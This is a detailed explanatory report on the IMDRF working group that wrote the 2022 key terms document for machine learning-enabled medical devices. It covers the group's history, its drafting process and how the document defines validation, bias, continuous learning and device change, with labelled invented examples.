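# The IMDRF Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices Working Group and its 2022 key terms document

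## How the working group was formed and wrote the document

*Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices: Key Terms and Definitions* is a vocabulary that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of medical device regulators, published in May 2022 under the reference number N67. IMDRF's Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices Working Group (the AIMD group), chaired by South Korea, wrote it over about twenty months, and it is the only document the group produced. It defines eleven terms, starting with "machine learning-enabled medical device", and discusses at more length a few that people in the field tend to confuse. It sets no requirements. It is meant to help regulators writing their own rules, and companies selling in several countries, use the same words to mean the same things.

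Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote for the task. In a typical medical use, a program learns from thousands of labelled scans to pick out a tumour in a new one.

### The forum and its idea of a medical device

IMDRF was formed in 2011 and had ten members when the AIMD group began: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. *出席2021年第20屆國際醫療器材法規管理論壇之視訊會議報告* (Wu (吳), Chien (簡) and colleagues, 2021), an official Taiwanese report on the forum's September 2021 meeting, describes how the forum runs. Representatives of the members' regulators form a Management Committee, which oversees the working groups. Members take turns hosting, and the forum meets twice a year to report progress to industry and collect opinions.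 Taiwan is not a member, so its officials could not attend the closed session on the last day, where the committee makes its decisions.

Members choose whether to use what the forum publishes. IMDRF (2025) keeps a table showing which jurisdictions have implemented, partly implemented or not implemented each document. For a 2013 document on medical software, the table lists eleven jurisdictions as having implemented it, including Brazil, China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, but not Australia, which has been a member throughout.

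That 2013 document defines "software as a medical device" as software that serves a medical purpose by itself, without being part of a hardware medical device. An app that assesses a photograph of a mole would qualify, but the program that drives an infusion pump would not. This category overlaps with AI devices, but machine learning can also be part of a scanner or a pump, and plenty of medical software doesn't use it. The two categories are easy to confuse, and Wil Vargas, a policy analyst at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), began a talk, *FDA Perspectives*, by asking for a show of hands from anyone who thought they were "literally the same thing".

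Both categories depend on what counts as a medical device in the first place. The AIMD group did not write a new definition. It took over one from a 2018 IMDRF document and reprinted it in its own draft, IMDRF's *Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2021). The definition has three parts:

- The product can be almost any article: an instrument, a machine, an implant, a laboratory reagent, a piece of software.
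- Its manufacturer must intend it for use on or for human beings for a medical purpose. The purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, compensating for an injury, supporting life, controlling conception, and providing information from specimens such as blood.
- Its main action must not be pharmacological, immunological or metabolic, which keeps medicines out.

Whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it to do. Two image classifiers could share nearly all their code, but if one were sold for finding tumours and the other for sorting holiday photographs, only the first would be a medical device. Jurisdictions also differ on whether disinfectants, aids for people with disabilities and cosmetic devices count as medical devices, and the AIMD group left those differences in place. The same product can therefore meet the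 shared definition of a machine learning medical device in one country but not in another.

### Why regulators wanted common words

Kang made the case for the project in a short slide presentation to the forum in September 2020, *Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices (AIMDs) Working Group Update*. Kang argued that machine learning and rapid data processing give AI devices a development cycle "significantly different from existing medical devices", that traditional regulation cannot manage them efficiently, and that regulators should share their views on terminology while the field was still new. Two years later, in IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices (AIMD) Working Group Update* (2022), the South Korean ministry warned that definitions could diverge if each jurisdiction set the scope and principles for itself. It said a common vocabulary would be the "cornerstone" of later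 IMDRF guidance on AI.

Kang offered little support for the first argument, but the reasoning behind it is simple. A regulator normally reviews a finished product, while a device that learns can be retrained on new data after it goes on sale. The group's draft lists learning from real-world use among the greatest benefits of such devices.

For the second argument there was already some evidence. Kang listed seven national documents as the group's starting material, and their titles alone show regulators carving up the field in different ways:

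| Regulator | Subject of its guidance, as titled |
| --- | --- |
| United States (FDA) | Modifications to "AI/machine learning-based software as a medical device" |
| Canada | Clinical applications of AI |
| Singapore | Safe use of AI medical devices in healthcare |
| South Korea (two documents) | Review and approval of "AI and big data based medical devices"; clinical validation of AI-based devices |
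| China | "Medical decision support software with deep learning" |
| Japan | "AI-assisted medical imaging systems" for diagnosis |

South Korean officials also presented their own definition at the forum's September 2019 meeting, describing an AI-based medical device as software that diagnoses or predicts disease by analysing medical information (IMDRF, 2019). That leaves out AI components built into hardware and, on a strict reading, treatment. By March 2021 the group, under South Korean chairmanship, had settled on a wider definition that covered stand-alone software, software inside a device and laboratory diagnostics.

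### Formation and membership

The working group was formed in 2020, and drafting and consultation followed in 2021. The IMDRF Management Committee approved the proposal for the new work on 25 June 2020, according to the record of IMDRF's September 2020 meeting (IMDRF, 2020). South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety became the group's chair the same day, according to Korea Biomedical Review's *Korea to chair working group on regulating AI medical device* (2020). The group first met on 13 August.

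South Korea was a plausible choice. The ministry had issued guidelines on approving AI devices in 2017, which it described as the world's first, and by July 2020 it had approved 36 AI devices from 15 Korean companies. The country was also open about its commercial interest. Lee Eui-kyung, the minister, said the chairmanship would help to "strengthen the export competitiveness of the domestic medical device industry". The Korean AI company VUNO called the election unanimous in publicity for one of its products, carried by NS Medical Devices. A VUNO employee was later a member of the group.

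Young-Kyu Kang, an official of the ministry, chaired the group. It had 45 members in March 2021, according to the roster in IMDRF's slides from that month, *Artificial Intelligence Medical Device (AIMD) Working Group Update*. Thirty-five came from regulators and health ministries, two from the World Health Organization, and eight from two industry associations, the Global Medical Technology Alliance and DITTA, which represents makers of imaging, radiotherapy and health IT products. South Korea had seven seats, Japan six and China five, together just over half of the government members. The United States had two. Philips, the Dutch device maker, had an employee in each industry delegation. The roster lists no hospitals, universities or patient organisations.

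Two of the 45, an Australian regulator and one of the Philips employees, are listed as also belonging to SC 42, the international standards committee for AI. SC 42 was then drafting ISO/IEC 22989, a general vocabulary of AI that the AIMD group relied on heavily.

By September 2021 the working group had 42 members, with about 31 at an average meeting. That is an awkward size for drafting, and the chair tried to shrink the group. IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence Medical Device (AIMD) Working Group Update* (2021) announced a limit of three members per country or organisation and 36 in total. The stated purpose was to hear from a wider range of organisations. Japan and China came down to three members each, but regulators from Argentina, the United Kingdom and Switzerland joined, and the final list on the group's page, IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices*, still has 42 names, including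 Kang's.

### From 28 candidate terms to a draft

The group met monthly and began by collecting the terms its members' regulators already used. Kang's September 2020 plan was to define "AI medical devices", but by March 2021 the planned document covered only devices that use machine learning, which excludes AI built on hand-written rules. The group probably made this change around October 2020, when it set the scope, but the progress slides don't include a reason for it.

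On 3 December 2020 the members had a list of 28 candidate terms. In February 2021 they set up two task forces to work out the details, leaving decisions on content and direction to the full group. One task force handled the definition and scope of a machine learning-enabled device, and the other handled the document's structure and the technical terms it would cite, according to 今川 (Imagawa, 2021), *IMDRF AI WGに係る活動について*, a talk on the group's work by Kuniki Imagawa, a member from Japan's device agency. The list was down to 25 terms in February and 17 by 30 March. The group finished its working draft on 31 May.

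Most of the definitions in that draft are borrowed. Apart from "machine learning-enabled medical device", it has eleven technical entries, and ten of them cite the draft of ISO/IEC 22989, three in modified form. The exception is "reference standard", the benchmark against which people judge a device's output. So the drafters mainly chose which computing terms a device regulator needs and adapted the definitions that fitted badly. Borrowing avoided creating a rival set of definitions, but it also tied the document to an unfinished standard. The group warned that definitions might need updating once the standards bodies published their final text.

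The work ran late, but the delay at the end was small:

| Step | Plan in September 2020 | Actual date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft goes to the Management Committee | March 2021 | 5 August 2021 |
| Public consultation | July to October 2021 | 29 September to 29 November 2021 |
| Final text goes to the committee | December 2021 | 28 January 2022 |
| Committee approves it | March 2022 | 21 April 2022 |

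The first step was five months late, but the last was only about one month late. The group made up most of the delay after the draft was written. The consultation was shorter than planned, and the members then had two months to deal with the comments.

### The consultation and the final text

The Management Committee approved the draft for a 60-day consultation at its closed session on 16 September 2021 (IMDRF, 2021), and the consultation opened on 29 September. The trade publication FDAnews, in *IMDRF Considers Harmonized Terms for Machine Learning-Enabled Devices*, called the text "draft guidance", and the South Korean ministry also used the word "guidance". The term is common for IMDRF documents but a little misleading here, because the draft explicitly states that it offers no guidelines for developing or evaluating these devices, or for managing their risks.

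Anyone could comment by filling in a template and e-mailing it to Kang. The comments are not on public record. The consultation page, IMDRF's *Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices*, has the draft and the blank template but no responses or list of respondents, so readers cannot tell which company, regulator or association asked for what.

The closest thing to an account of the revisions is a 2023 talk by Imagawa, *IMDRF AI WGに係る活動について* (今川 [Imagawa], 2023). He said that the substance had not changed and named three main revisions made in response to the comments. The group changed the title to make clear that the document is about machine learning, dropping the phrase "a subset of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices". It stated that the labels in the explanatory diagrams are not defined terms. It also added notes to the entry on bias. Imagawa was speaking for himself, not his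 agency, and did not say who had proposed the revisions.

He did not mention one visible change, to the entry on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward or none, and adjusts its strategy to earn more. The September 2021 draft gave the term its own entry, with the definition from ISO/IEC 22989. The final document has no such entry and mentions the term only in a footnote, for reasons that are not on record.

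That deletion explains most of the confusion over how many terms the document covers. The ministry's 2022 slides list 16, made up of eleven definitions and five subjects for discussion. The draft has twelve definitions and five subjects, which add up to the 17 terms chosen in March 2021. The September 2021 slides give a total of 18, with six discussion subjects instead of five, but do not itemise them. The extra subject may come from counting changes to a device and changes to its surroundings separately, as the draft discusses them under separate headings. Supervised, unsupervised and semi-supervised learning are each counted twice in the total of 16, once as a definition and once as a subject for discussion, so the number of different terms is 13.

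The Management Committee approved publication on 21 April 2022. According to IMDRF (2022), it agreed at the same session to make the United Kingdom a full member. The document is dated 6 May, and IMDRF posted it on 9 May. BioWorld's *IMDRF posts guidelines for terms and definitions for machine learning algorithms* welcomed it as a key development if the world's regulations were to avoid a "hopeless state of balkanization". Kang had made the same argument in milder language in 2020. The South Korean ministry posted a Korean version on its website.

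In September 2022, the group planned to continue meeting for another six months and to ask the Management Committee in February 2023 to extend its work. But in January 2023 the committee approved a new project on good practice in machine learning, to be run by a new group with American and British chairs, and the AIMD group dissolved. According to Imagawa, it dissolved because it had completed its main task of writing terms and definitions.

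## What counts as a machine learning-enabled device, and the words for building and testing one

The working group defines a machine learning-enabled medical device (MLMD) as "a medical device that uses machine learning, in part or in whole ...". The wording of this central definition did not change between the 2021 draft and the final document.

To count as a machine learning-enabled medical device, a product must first be a medical device. IMDRF put this in a separate note in the draft, presumably because it is easy to start from the technology instead. A program sold for sorting holiday photographs does not qualify, however much machine learning it uses. Most jurisdictions count accessories as medical devices while others define them separately, and the group meant its terms to apply in both cases.

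"In part" covers devices in which machine learning does one job among many. An infusion pump with a motor, a battery, an alarm and a small learned program that recognises a blocked tube would qualify, because the definition sets no minimum share for machine learning.

The words "medical purpose" are harder to apply. Speech recognition that only lets a surgeon log in to a workstation presumably doesn't count. But the draft's examples of what MLMDs do include "workflow optimization", which may or may not have a medical purpose. Moving suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's queue probably serves diagnosis, but sharing scans evenly among the staff on shift probably doesn't. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a later draft, uses "intended purpose" without the word "medical", though it cites the 2022 document for the definition.

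### Four test cases

The cases below are illustrations and do not come from the document.

If a company trains a model to find tumours in scans, freezes it, and sells the same version for ten years, the product is still an MLMD. The definition depends on whether the device uses machine learning, and a device can do that with a model that has stopped learning.

A hospital program that warns of sepsis when temperature, pulse and white cell count all cross limits written by doctors is not an MLMD, because nothing in it came from machine learning. Many people would still call it AI. The draft lists rule-based "expert systems" as one kind of AI, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an expert system as an AI system built on knowledge from human experts. This is the published version of the standard from which the group borrowed most of its terms.

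Hip implants are not MLMDs just because their maker uses machine learning to schedule production. The implants themselves would have to use it.

The last case is unclear. Engineers building a heart monitor run a learning program over old patient records to find the best heart rate for triggering the alarm. The program finds 128 beats per minute, and they type that number into the monitor's ordinary code. The finished device only compares the patient's heart rate with that number. Arguably it uses no machine learning at all, since the same number might have come from a textbook. But the number could also count as a learned parameter and the comparison as a very small model, since a decision tree, a standard machine learning method, can consist of exactly one such split. The second reading seems to fit the definition's wording slightly better, but it would also cover many simple devices that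 nobody worries about. The definition does not settle where ordinary statistics ends and machine learning begins, so a regulator who attaches duties to the term would have to decide.

### Training algorithms and models

The final document distinguishes an ML training algorithm from an ML model. The training algorithm is the software procedure that sets a model's parameters by analysing data. The model, which people often call "the algorithm", is the mathematical construct that results from training and produces an inference or prediction from new input.

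Parameters are the numbers inside the model, and a model that analyzes images can have millions of them. In a common training method, the model makes a prediction about a scan, and the training algorithm measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The algorithm repeats this over thousands of scans. After training, the company can ship the model without the training algorithm, unless the device is meant to keep learning in use.

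The draft described an "ML algorithm" as a software procedure "developed using ML", and an ML model as the result of training an ML algorithm with data. The algorithm was therefore both a product of machine learning and something still to be trained. Adding the word "training" to the name fixed most of this inconsistency. The group also changed its description of machine learning to match, from computer algorithms learning through data in the draft to training algorithms developing models by analysing data in the final text.

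The fix is incomplete, because the final document still lists neural networks as a type of training algorithm. A neural network takes in a scan and outputs a prediction, which makes it a model by the document's own definition. The training algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters. Decision trees are also on the list, but the tree is the model, and the training algorithm is the procedure that builds it. The list probably came from the ISO/IEC standard, where the same four examples appear under the heading "Examples of machine learning algorithms". Specialists will hardly notice, but the error could confuse a company that replaces one kind of network with another and has to report what it changed. Under the definition it changed the model, but under the list it changed the training algorithm.

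"Training" has its own entry. ITU's *Common unified terms in artificial intelligence for health* (2022) quotes the standard's definition, a process "to establish or to improve" a model's parameters. In its draft, the group changed this to a process "intended to" do so, which is sensible because training sometimes makes a model worse.

### What "supervised" means

The document defines three kinds of machine learning by the data used in training. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan.

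- Supervised machine learning uses labelled data. The model learns to get from the input to a known answer.
- Unsupervised machine learning uses unlabelled data. The program looks for patterns without a known answer, for instance by sorting patients into groups with similar blood results.
- Semi-supervised machine learning uses both. A company might have radiologists label 1,000 scans and train on those together with 20,000 unlabelled ones.

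Labels are one kind of annotation, a term the draft uses for attaching descriptive information to data without changing the data. The hospital's name and the scanner model are also annotations, but they are not labels for a tumour detector because it doesn't have to predict them.

The draft's discussion section also described semi-supervised learning as a mix of supervised and unsupervised learning. That is looser than the definition, since a developer could run an unsupervised step and then a separate supervised one without training on labelled and unlabelled data together. There is no entry for self-supervised learning, in which a program makes its own labels by hiding part of the data and predicting it. Large language models get most of their training this way. Self-supervised learning would presumably fall under the definition of unsupervised learning, because no person has labelled the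 data, but the training itself looks much more like supervised learning.

The group wrote more about what "supervised" does not mean. The term has nothing to do with whether a person oversees the software, how much autonomy it has in the clinic, or whether it updates itself. A model trained by supervised learning could run overnight and send out results that no doctor checks. A doctor or hospital manager could easily misread "unsupervised" as a warning that nobody is watching the device, even if a pathologist reviews every output.

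### Data, benchmarks and reliability

A training dataset is the data used to train a model. A test dataset is data kept out of training and used afterwards to check what the model has learned. They are kept separate because a model can do very well on the scans it was trained on by memorising their quirks. The group's draft required that test data be kept out of training, and ISO/IEC's published standard also keeps it separate from the data used for tuning.

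The document defines a reference standard as an "objectively determined benchmark" that serves as the expected result in training, comparison or assessment. The draft gave "ground truth" and "gold standard" as examples, but "ground truth" has a weaker meaning in the ISO/IEC standard. There it is the value attached to a piece of labelled data, which, according to a note, may not match reality.

If two of three radiologists call a shadow on a lung scan cancer, their majority vote can serve as ground truth in the ISO/IEC sense even if a biopsy later finds no cancer. Whether the vote is "objectively determined" is debatable, and the definition includes no test for it. Many conditions can't be confirmed by biopsy, so a panel of experts is the best benchmark available. If a model agrees with such a panel 95% of the time, that figure measures how often it matches the panel's opinion, including when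 the panel is wrong.

Reliability is the "property of consistent intended behavior and results". A model that misses the same small tumour every time it processes the scan is consistent but not reliable, because missing the tumour is not intended. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so a manufacturer still has to specify how consistent the device should be and under what conditions.

### Bias

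The document defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". The draft had the same definition, but the group later rewrote the explanation under it.

The draft's note contrasted bias in data science, the tendency of a statistic to come out too high or too low, with bias in law, a prejudiced view of a person or group. The draft chose the data science meaning, which did not fit its own definition of bias as a difference in treatment. A blood test that reads 5% too high for every patient is statistically biased but treats all patients the same.

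The final text draws instead on ISO/IEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, published in November 2021, when the group's public consultation was open or had just closed. The report defines statistical bias separately, as a consistent numerical offset from the true value. It also counts any kind of action as "treatment", including perception and prediction, so a model can treat patients differently just by reading their scans differently.

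The final document uses leukaemia detection as an example of wanted bias. A device that detects the disease should be biased towards detecting it, which means responding differently to samples that contain leukaemic cells. ISO/IEC's report argues more generally that a program that sorts things into classes cannot work without bias, because if it treated everything equally it would give everything the same label.

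The leukaemia device has an unwanted bias if it works better in one age group than in another, for example if it finds 95 of every 100 cases in adults but only 80 of every 100 in children. One likely cause is a training dataset with few children in it. *Inequity in imaging* (2025), a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, describes the same effect in imaging. When the data are skewed by age, sex, race or social class, the tool performs better for the group it was trained on.

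Bias is not the same as unfairness. ISO/IEC's report uses "bias" for the inputs and workings of a system and "fairness" for its effects on people, and it does not define fairness because views of it vary so much between cultures and over time. A university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications is biased towards them but can still be fair. If it rejected every applicant, it would be unbiased, but the qualified applicants would reasonably call it unfair. Similarly, a leukaemia device that missed half of all cases in every age group would perform badly despite having no age bias.

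They can also coincide. The report lists poorer service for some groups as a potentially unfair harm, and the gap between adults and children would be an example. But using age is not automatically wrong in medicine. According to the report, sorting people by age may be unacceptable in hiring and essential in judging a treatment.

### Validation

"Validation" causes the most trouble, because device regulators and machine learning engineers both use it constantly and mean different things.

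For a regulator, validation means examining a device and providing objective evidence that the "particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". The group took this definition from *Design Control Guidance For Medical Device Manufacturers* (1999), published by IMDRF's predecessor, the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF). GHTF had archived the guidance in 2005 as out of date, but the wording remained in use. An article in the library of RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, quotes nearly the same words from the US Quality System Regulation. The definition in the general quality standard ISO 9000, which ITU's glossary quotes, is a little weaker because it requires evidence that the requirements "have been fulfilled", not that the device can go on fulfilling them.

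According to the document, validation in machine learning can mean data curation (choosing datasets, managing them and checking their quality) or model tuning. In tuning, developers adjust hyperparameters, which are settings that are not learned during training, such as the number of layers in a neural network.

An invented example shows how much these differ. A company wants to sell software that finds lung tumours on scans, and it requires the software to find at least 80% of them. (A real requirement would also limit false alarms.) The company collects 10,400 scans, each from a different patient, and discards 400 that are blurred or duplicated. It randomly assigns 7,000 of the remaining 10,000 to training, 1,500 to tuning and 1,500 to testing.

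The engineers train five versions of the model on the 7,000 scans, each with different hyperparameters. They then run all five on the tuning set, which contains 300 scans with tumours. The best version finds 279 of them, or 93%, so they keep it. On the test set, which also has 300 scans with tumours, it finds 270, or 90%. A small drop like this is normal, because the engineers picked this version for its score on the tuning set, and part of that score was luck. Finally, radiologists at four other hospitals use the software on 800 new patients, of whom 200 have tumours. It finds 168, or 84%.

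| Step | Data | In machine learning | In device regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curation | 10,400 scans, cut to 10,000 | Sometimes "data validation" | Preparation |
| Training | 7,000 scans | Training | Development |
| Tuning | 1,500 scans | Often "validation" | Development |
| Testing | 1,500 scans | Testing | Evidence that may support validation |
| Clinical study | 800 new patients | Testing on outside data | Part of "validation" |

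If the company writes that its model "achieved 93% in validation", an engineer will understand that this score was used to choose between five versions, but a regulator may mistake it for evidence that the product works in patients, where the figure was 84%. Even 84% is not quite enough evidence, because with only 200 tumours the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 88%, and the bottom of that range is below the company's own requirement. Validating the whole device would also require other evidence, such as evidence that radiologists understand the display.

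Medical researchers often use "validation" for what engineers call testing, another meaning that the document does not list. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) calls the use of held-out test sets "internal validation", and ITU's glossary defines "external validation" as evaluating a model on independent data that it has not seen before. ITU reserves "clinical validation" for studies of the whole system in the clinical pathway, which would include the company's last step. Running the model only on stored scans from the four hospitals would have been external validation.

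The distinction matters in practice. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) cites a review of deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) that researchers had tested on outside data. Most models did worse on the outside data than on their own, and almost a quarter scored more than 0.10 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

The group advised giving the context whenever "validation" refers to tuning or curation. For tuning, the draft added only that device developers "may" avoid the word in that sense, while the final text states that this sense "should be avoided" in medical device development. This is still a recommendation, and it fits poorly with ISO/IEC's vocabulary, which uses "validation data" as a term distinct from test data.

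The group's document may do little to change how people use the word "validation". *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (2020), a study of papers on deep learning for medical imaging, found that 58.7% used the word for tuning alone. Papers in higher-impact journals were slightly more likely to use it for testing. The study concluded that trying to enforce any single usage would probably be futile. A year after the group's advice, *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)* (2023), a reporting guideline for studies that extract measurements from medical images, still called the tuning data the "validation set". The tutorial *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* (2025) recommends naming the exact kind of validation each time, such as "external validation" or "5-fold cross-validation". This is close to the group's advice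 on context, and it seems more realistic than hoping that one of the fields will stop using the word.

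## Continuous learning, locked devices and the description of change

The central definition covers both a tumour detector that never changes after sale and a program that adjusts itself after every patient, so the working group dealt with change separately. It defined two kinds of learning, warned readers about the word "locked", and listed the aspects of a change worth describing.

An invented product illustrates these terms. Three hospitals use a program that warns nurses when a ward patient is getting worse. Every 15 minutes it reads the patient's pulse, blood pressure and latest laboratory results, calculates a risk score, and sounds an alert if the score is above a limit. Neither the product nor its classification comes from the document.

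### Continuous and batch learning

In IMDRF's wording, continuous learning is training "that leads to change of an MLMD with each exposure to data" and takes place on an ongoing basis during the operation phase of the device's life cycle. That makes four conditions:

- There is training, meaning that software sets or adjusts the model's parameters. Storing a patient's readings for later is not enough.
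- The training changes the device with each exposure to data. If the program trained a second model in the background but kept using the old one, the device would not have changed.
- The training is ongoing. A single adjustment on the day of installation would not count.
- It happens during operation, while hospitals are using the device.

"Each exposure to data" is the hardest condition to take literally. The ward program reads a patient's data 288 times over a three-day stay, but it can't learn much from those readings until it receives the outcome (whether the patient got worse). If it updates then, it has changed once after 288 readings. The group presumably meant exposure to data that the device can learn from, since otherwise hardly any medical program would meet the condition.

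A note under the same entry describes batch learning, which changes the device through discrete updates, based on defined sets of data, at distinct points before or during operation. Both kinds of learning can therefore happen while the device is in use. A maker uses batch learning if it collects data on 6,000 admissions between January and March, retrains the model on it and releases the new version on 1 April, whereas a program that adjusts itself after each patient's outcome is learning continuously.

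Batch learning can also happen before operation, so the term covers the original training of nearly every device on the market, including the tumour detector that never changes. A company that writes only "this device uses batch learning" has therefore not said whether the product will change after sale.

The group adapted its definition of continuous learning from the draft of ISO/IEC 22989, and the published standard is broader. ISO/IEC defines the term as "incremental training" of an AI system on an ongoing basis during operation, with "continual learning" and "lifelong learning" as synonyms. It omits IMDRF's condition about each exposure to data. "Incremental" suggests that training builds on the existing model instead of starting again, but it doesn't specify the size of the steps. A ward program that updated itself every night from that day's patients would easily fit the ISO/IEC definition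 but would be hard to fit under IMDRF's. In its guidance on the risks of these devices, ISO also notes that a model may need retraining after a period of use or may learn continuously from patient data.

### What "locked" means

The group describes a device as being in a locked state when changes are not permitted. Locked is therefore a condition that a device can enter and leave, rather than a type of device. The group did not specify who decides whether changes are permitted. The manufacturer may have switched learning off, a hospital may have refused updates, or a regulator may have forbidden changes that the software can still make.

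The group also recorded two other uses of "locked". Some people call a device locked if its developer built it with machine learning but does not currently intend to modify it. Others call any device locked if it does not perform continuous learning.

Suppose the maker of the ward program retrains it every quarter, and the hospitals' copies cannot change between updates. The program is locked if "locked" means that it does no continuous learning, but not if the term depends on the developer's intentions, because the next update is already scheduled. In the group's own sense, it is locked for most of the quarter and unlocked on the day of the update.

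A hospital that buys this program as a "locked" device might reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to behave the same way next year. The group advised people to explain what they mean whenever they use the word, which is more realistic than trying to ban the two other uses. In this case the maker could write that the parameters change only in quarterly updates, which would make the word "locked" unnecessary.

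### Describing a change to the device

The group's scheme for describing changes leaves out ordinary software patches, operating system updates and cybersecurity improvements. These can matter for safety, but they affect medical devices of every kind, and the group wanted to describe what is peculiar to machine learning. The scheme has five aspects:

- **Cause** is the source of the change, such as retraining with new data, a new training method or tuning.
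- **Effect** is what is different afterwards. Performance may have changed, or the inputs, the outputs or even the intended use.
- **Trigger** is the event that prompts the change. It could be a scheduled date, a fall in performance below a threshold, the arrival of enough new data, feedback from users or a change in the device's surroundings.
- **Domain** is how far the change extends. A homogeneous change is the same everywhere, while a heterogeneous one can be specific to a clinic, a region or a group of patients.
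- **Effectuation** is where the mechanism that carries out the change is located. It is external if the developer or user updates the device, and internal if an algorithm inside the device does so.

The scheme uses "cause" in an unusual way. If a program retrains itself after its performance falls, then in the group's terms, the fall is the trigger and the retraining is the cause, because the retraining altered the device. Most people would say that the fall caused the retraining, so the two terms are easy to mix up.

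The 2021 draft named a sixth aspect, "timing", but didn't explain it, although it gave each of the other five a paragraph. The final document dropped it, perhaps because a trigger can already specify timing, as a scheduled date does. However, a hospital given the trigger "sensitivity below 0.80" would know what will prompt a change but not whether to expect one every week or every five years.

The draft also stated that a change to a device could include a modification to its model, algorithm, weights or parameters. (Weights are the parameters of a neural network.) The final text omits this, so it is less clear about which parts of a product must change before the scheme applies.

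### Changes around the device

An unmodified device can start to perform differently because of an environmental change, which the group defines as a modification to the device's setting relative to the data used in development. The group gives this kind of change only three aspects: cause, effect and domain. It leaves out trigger and effectuation, presumably because an environmental change needs no mechanism in the device to carry it out.

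IMDRF's draft gives three kinds of cause. The inputs may change in format or quality, for instance because another company's software now processes the images first, or because someone has deliberately manipulated them to cause errors. The patients may change, as when a hospital begins to serve an older population. Clinical practice may also change. If doctors start treating a condition earlier, the treatment can hide the signs the model learned to recognise.

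The last cause is awkward for makers of warning systems because a successful product can bring it about. If nurses respond to the ward program's alerts by giving fluids early, fewer patients will show the falling blood pressure that the model was trained to detect. As the hospital's care improves, its data will therefore become less like the training data.

The effect of an environmental change can be better or worse performance, effectiveness or safety. The domain is again homogeneous or heterogeneous, but the draft describes a homogeneous environmental change as uniform over "some" groups or settings, so the label depends on which groups or settings are considered. A new blood pressure monitor on every ward of one hospital is a homogeneous change within that hospital and a heterogeneous one across all three. The label is therefore useful only if the writer states which places or patients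 it refers to.

### Four changes in three hospitals

Four things could happen to the ward program.

The maker could retrain it every quarter on data from all three hospitals and send each of them the same new version.

The program could also come with a function that recalibrates it at a single site. Suppose that at one hospital its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients for whom it gave an alert, falls from 0.86 (172 of 200) to 0.78 (156 of 200). This is below the maker's minimum of 0.80, so the program refits the two numbers that convert the model's raw output into a risk score. Patients there now get higher scores and more of them cross the alert threshold, which catches more of the deteriorating patients but also produces more false alarms. The refit counts as training if those two numbers are parameters of the model, which they probably are, because software set them by analysing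 data.

In a third version, each hospital's copy updates itself whenever it receives a patient's outcome.

Finally, one hospital could buy a new laboratory analyser that gives slightly lower readings for lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood of very ill patients. The model would stay fixed but would now underestimate the risk.

| Aspect | Quarterly retraining | Recalibration at one site | Update after every outcome | New analyser |
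| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | Device | Device | Device | Environment |
| Learning | Batch | Batch | Continuous | None |
| Cause | Retraining with added data | Refitting on recent local data | Training on one new outcome | Lower laboratory readings |
| Effect | Different performance at all sites | More alerts at that site | Small shift in scores | More missed patients |
| Trigger | Scheduled date | Sensitivity below 0.80 | Arrival of an outcome | Not part of the scheme |
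| Domain | Homogeneous | Heterogeneous | Heterogeneous | Heterogeneous |
| Effectuation | External | Internal | Internal | Not part of the scheme |

The domain of the third change depends on whether the three copies pool their outcomes. If they did, and stayed identical, the change would be homogeneous. As described, the hospitals start with the same model but soon have three different ones, and after 1,000 outcomes each copy has been updated 1,000 times. An engineer investigating a missed patient would need to know which hospital's copy was involved and what state it was in that day.

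One of these changes can also cause another. The new analyser might have caused sensitivity to fall to 0.78, in which case an environmental change leads to a device change. The group's list of triggers includes both environmental changes and performance thresholds, so either could go in the "trigger" row for the recalibration. A careful report would mention both. If it gave only the threshold, readers would not learn that the laboratory readings had shifted, and other products in the hospital may rely on the same readings.

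### Where the definitions run out

The group did not classify any borderline cases, so the analysis here is this report's own. The definitions do establish that a device can change after sale without learning continuously, and that its performance can change even if the device does not. A device can also update itself without learning continuously, as in the recalibration example, because internal effectuation and continuous learning are separate ideas.

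Nightly updates are harder to classify because the answer could depend on how many outcomes a hospital records, which would be odd. Suppose the ward program retrains itself at 2 a.m. on the day's outcomes. At a large hospital with 40 outcomes a day, this is a discrete update from a defined set of data at a distinct point, which is batch learning. At a small hospital with one outcome a day, the same software changes after each new outcome, which looks like continuous learning.

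Batch and continuous learning are hard to separate because computers make all updates in discrete steps. Even an update after a single patient uses a defined set of data, a set of one. The two definitions describe the ends of a scale well but include no rule for dividing the middle. Safety probably depends more on whether anyone tests the new version before it reaches patients. A nightly update with an automatic test and a way to restore the previous version could be safer than a quarterly update without either, and the terms "batch" and "continuous" don't convey this difference.

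The terms "internal" and "external" leave a similar gap. Many programs run on the maker's servers instead of a machine in the hospital. If software on those servers retrains the model and installs the new version without the developer or anyone else being involved, the mechanism is outside the hospital but arguably inside the device.

Generative models, which produce new text or images, are the most difficult case. Suppose the maker adds one that summarises each patient's record for the next shift. The model receives the hospital's treatment guidelines as text along with the record. When the hospital revises its guidelines, the summaries change but the model's parameters do not. No training has taken place, so this is neither continuous nor batch learning. It is plausibly an environmental change, because the model now receives different input.

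If the maker instead rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives at every hospital, the change looks more like a homogeneous, external one. The draft's list of causes covers retraining, models and tuning, but not rewritten instructions. The list is not exhaustive, so a regulator could add them.

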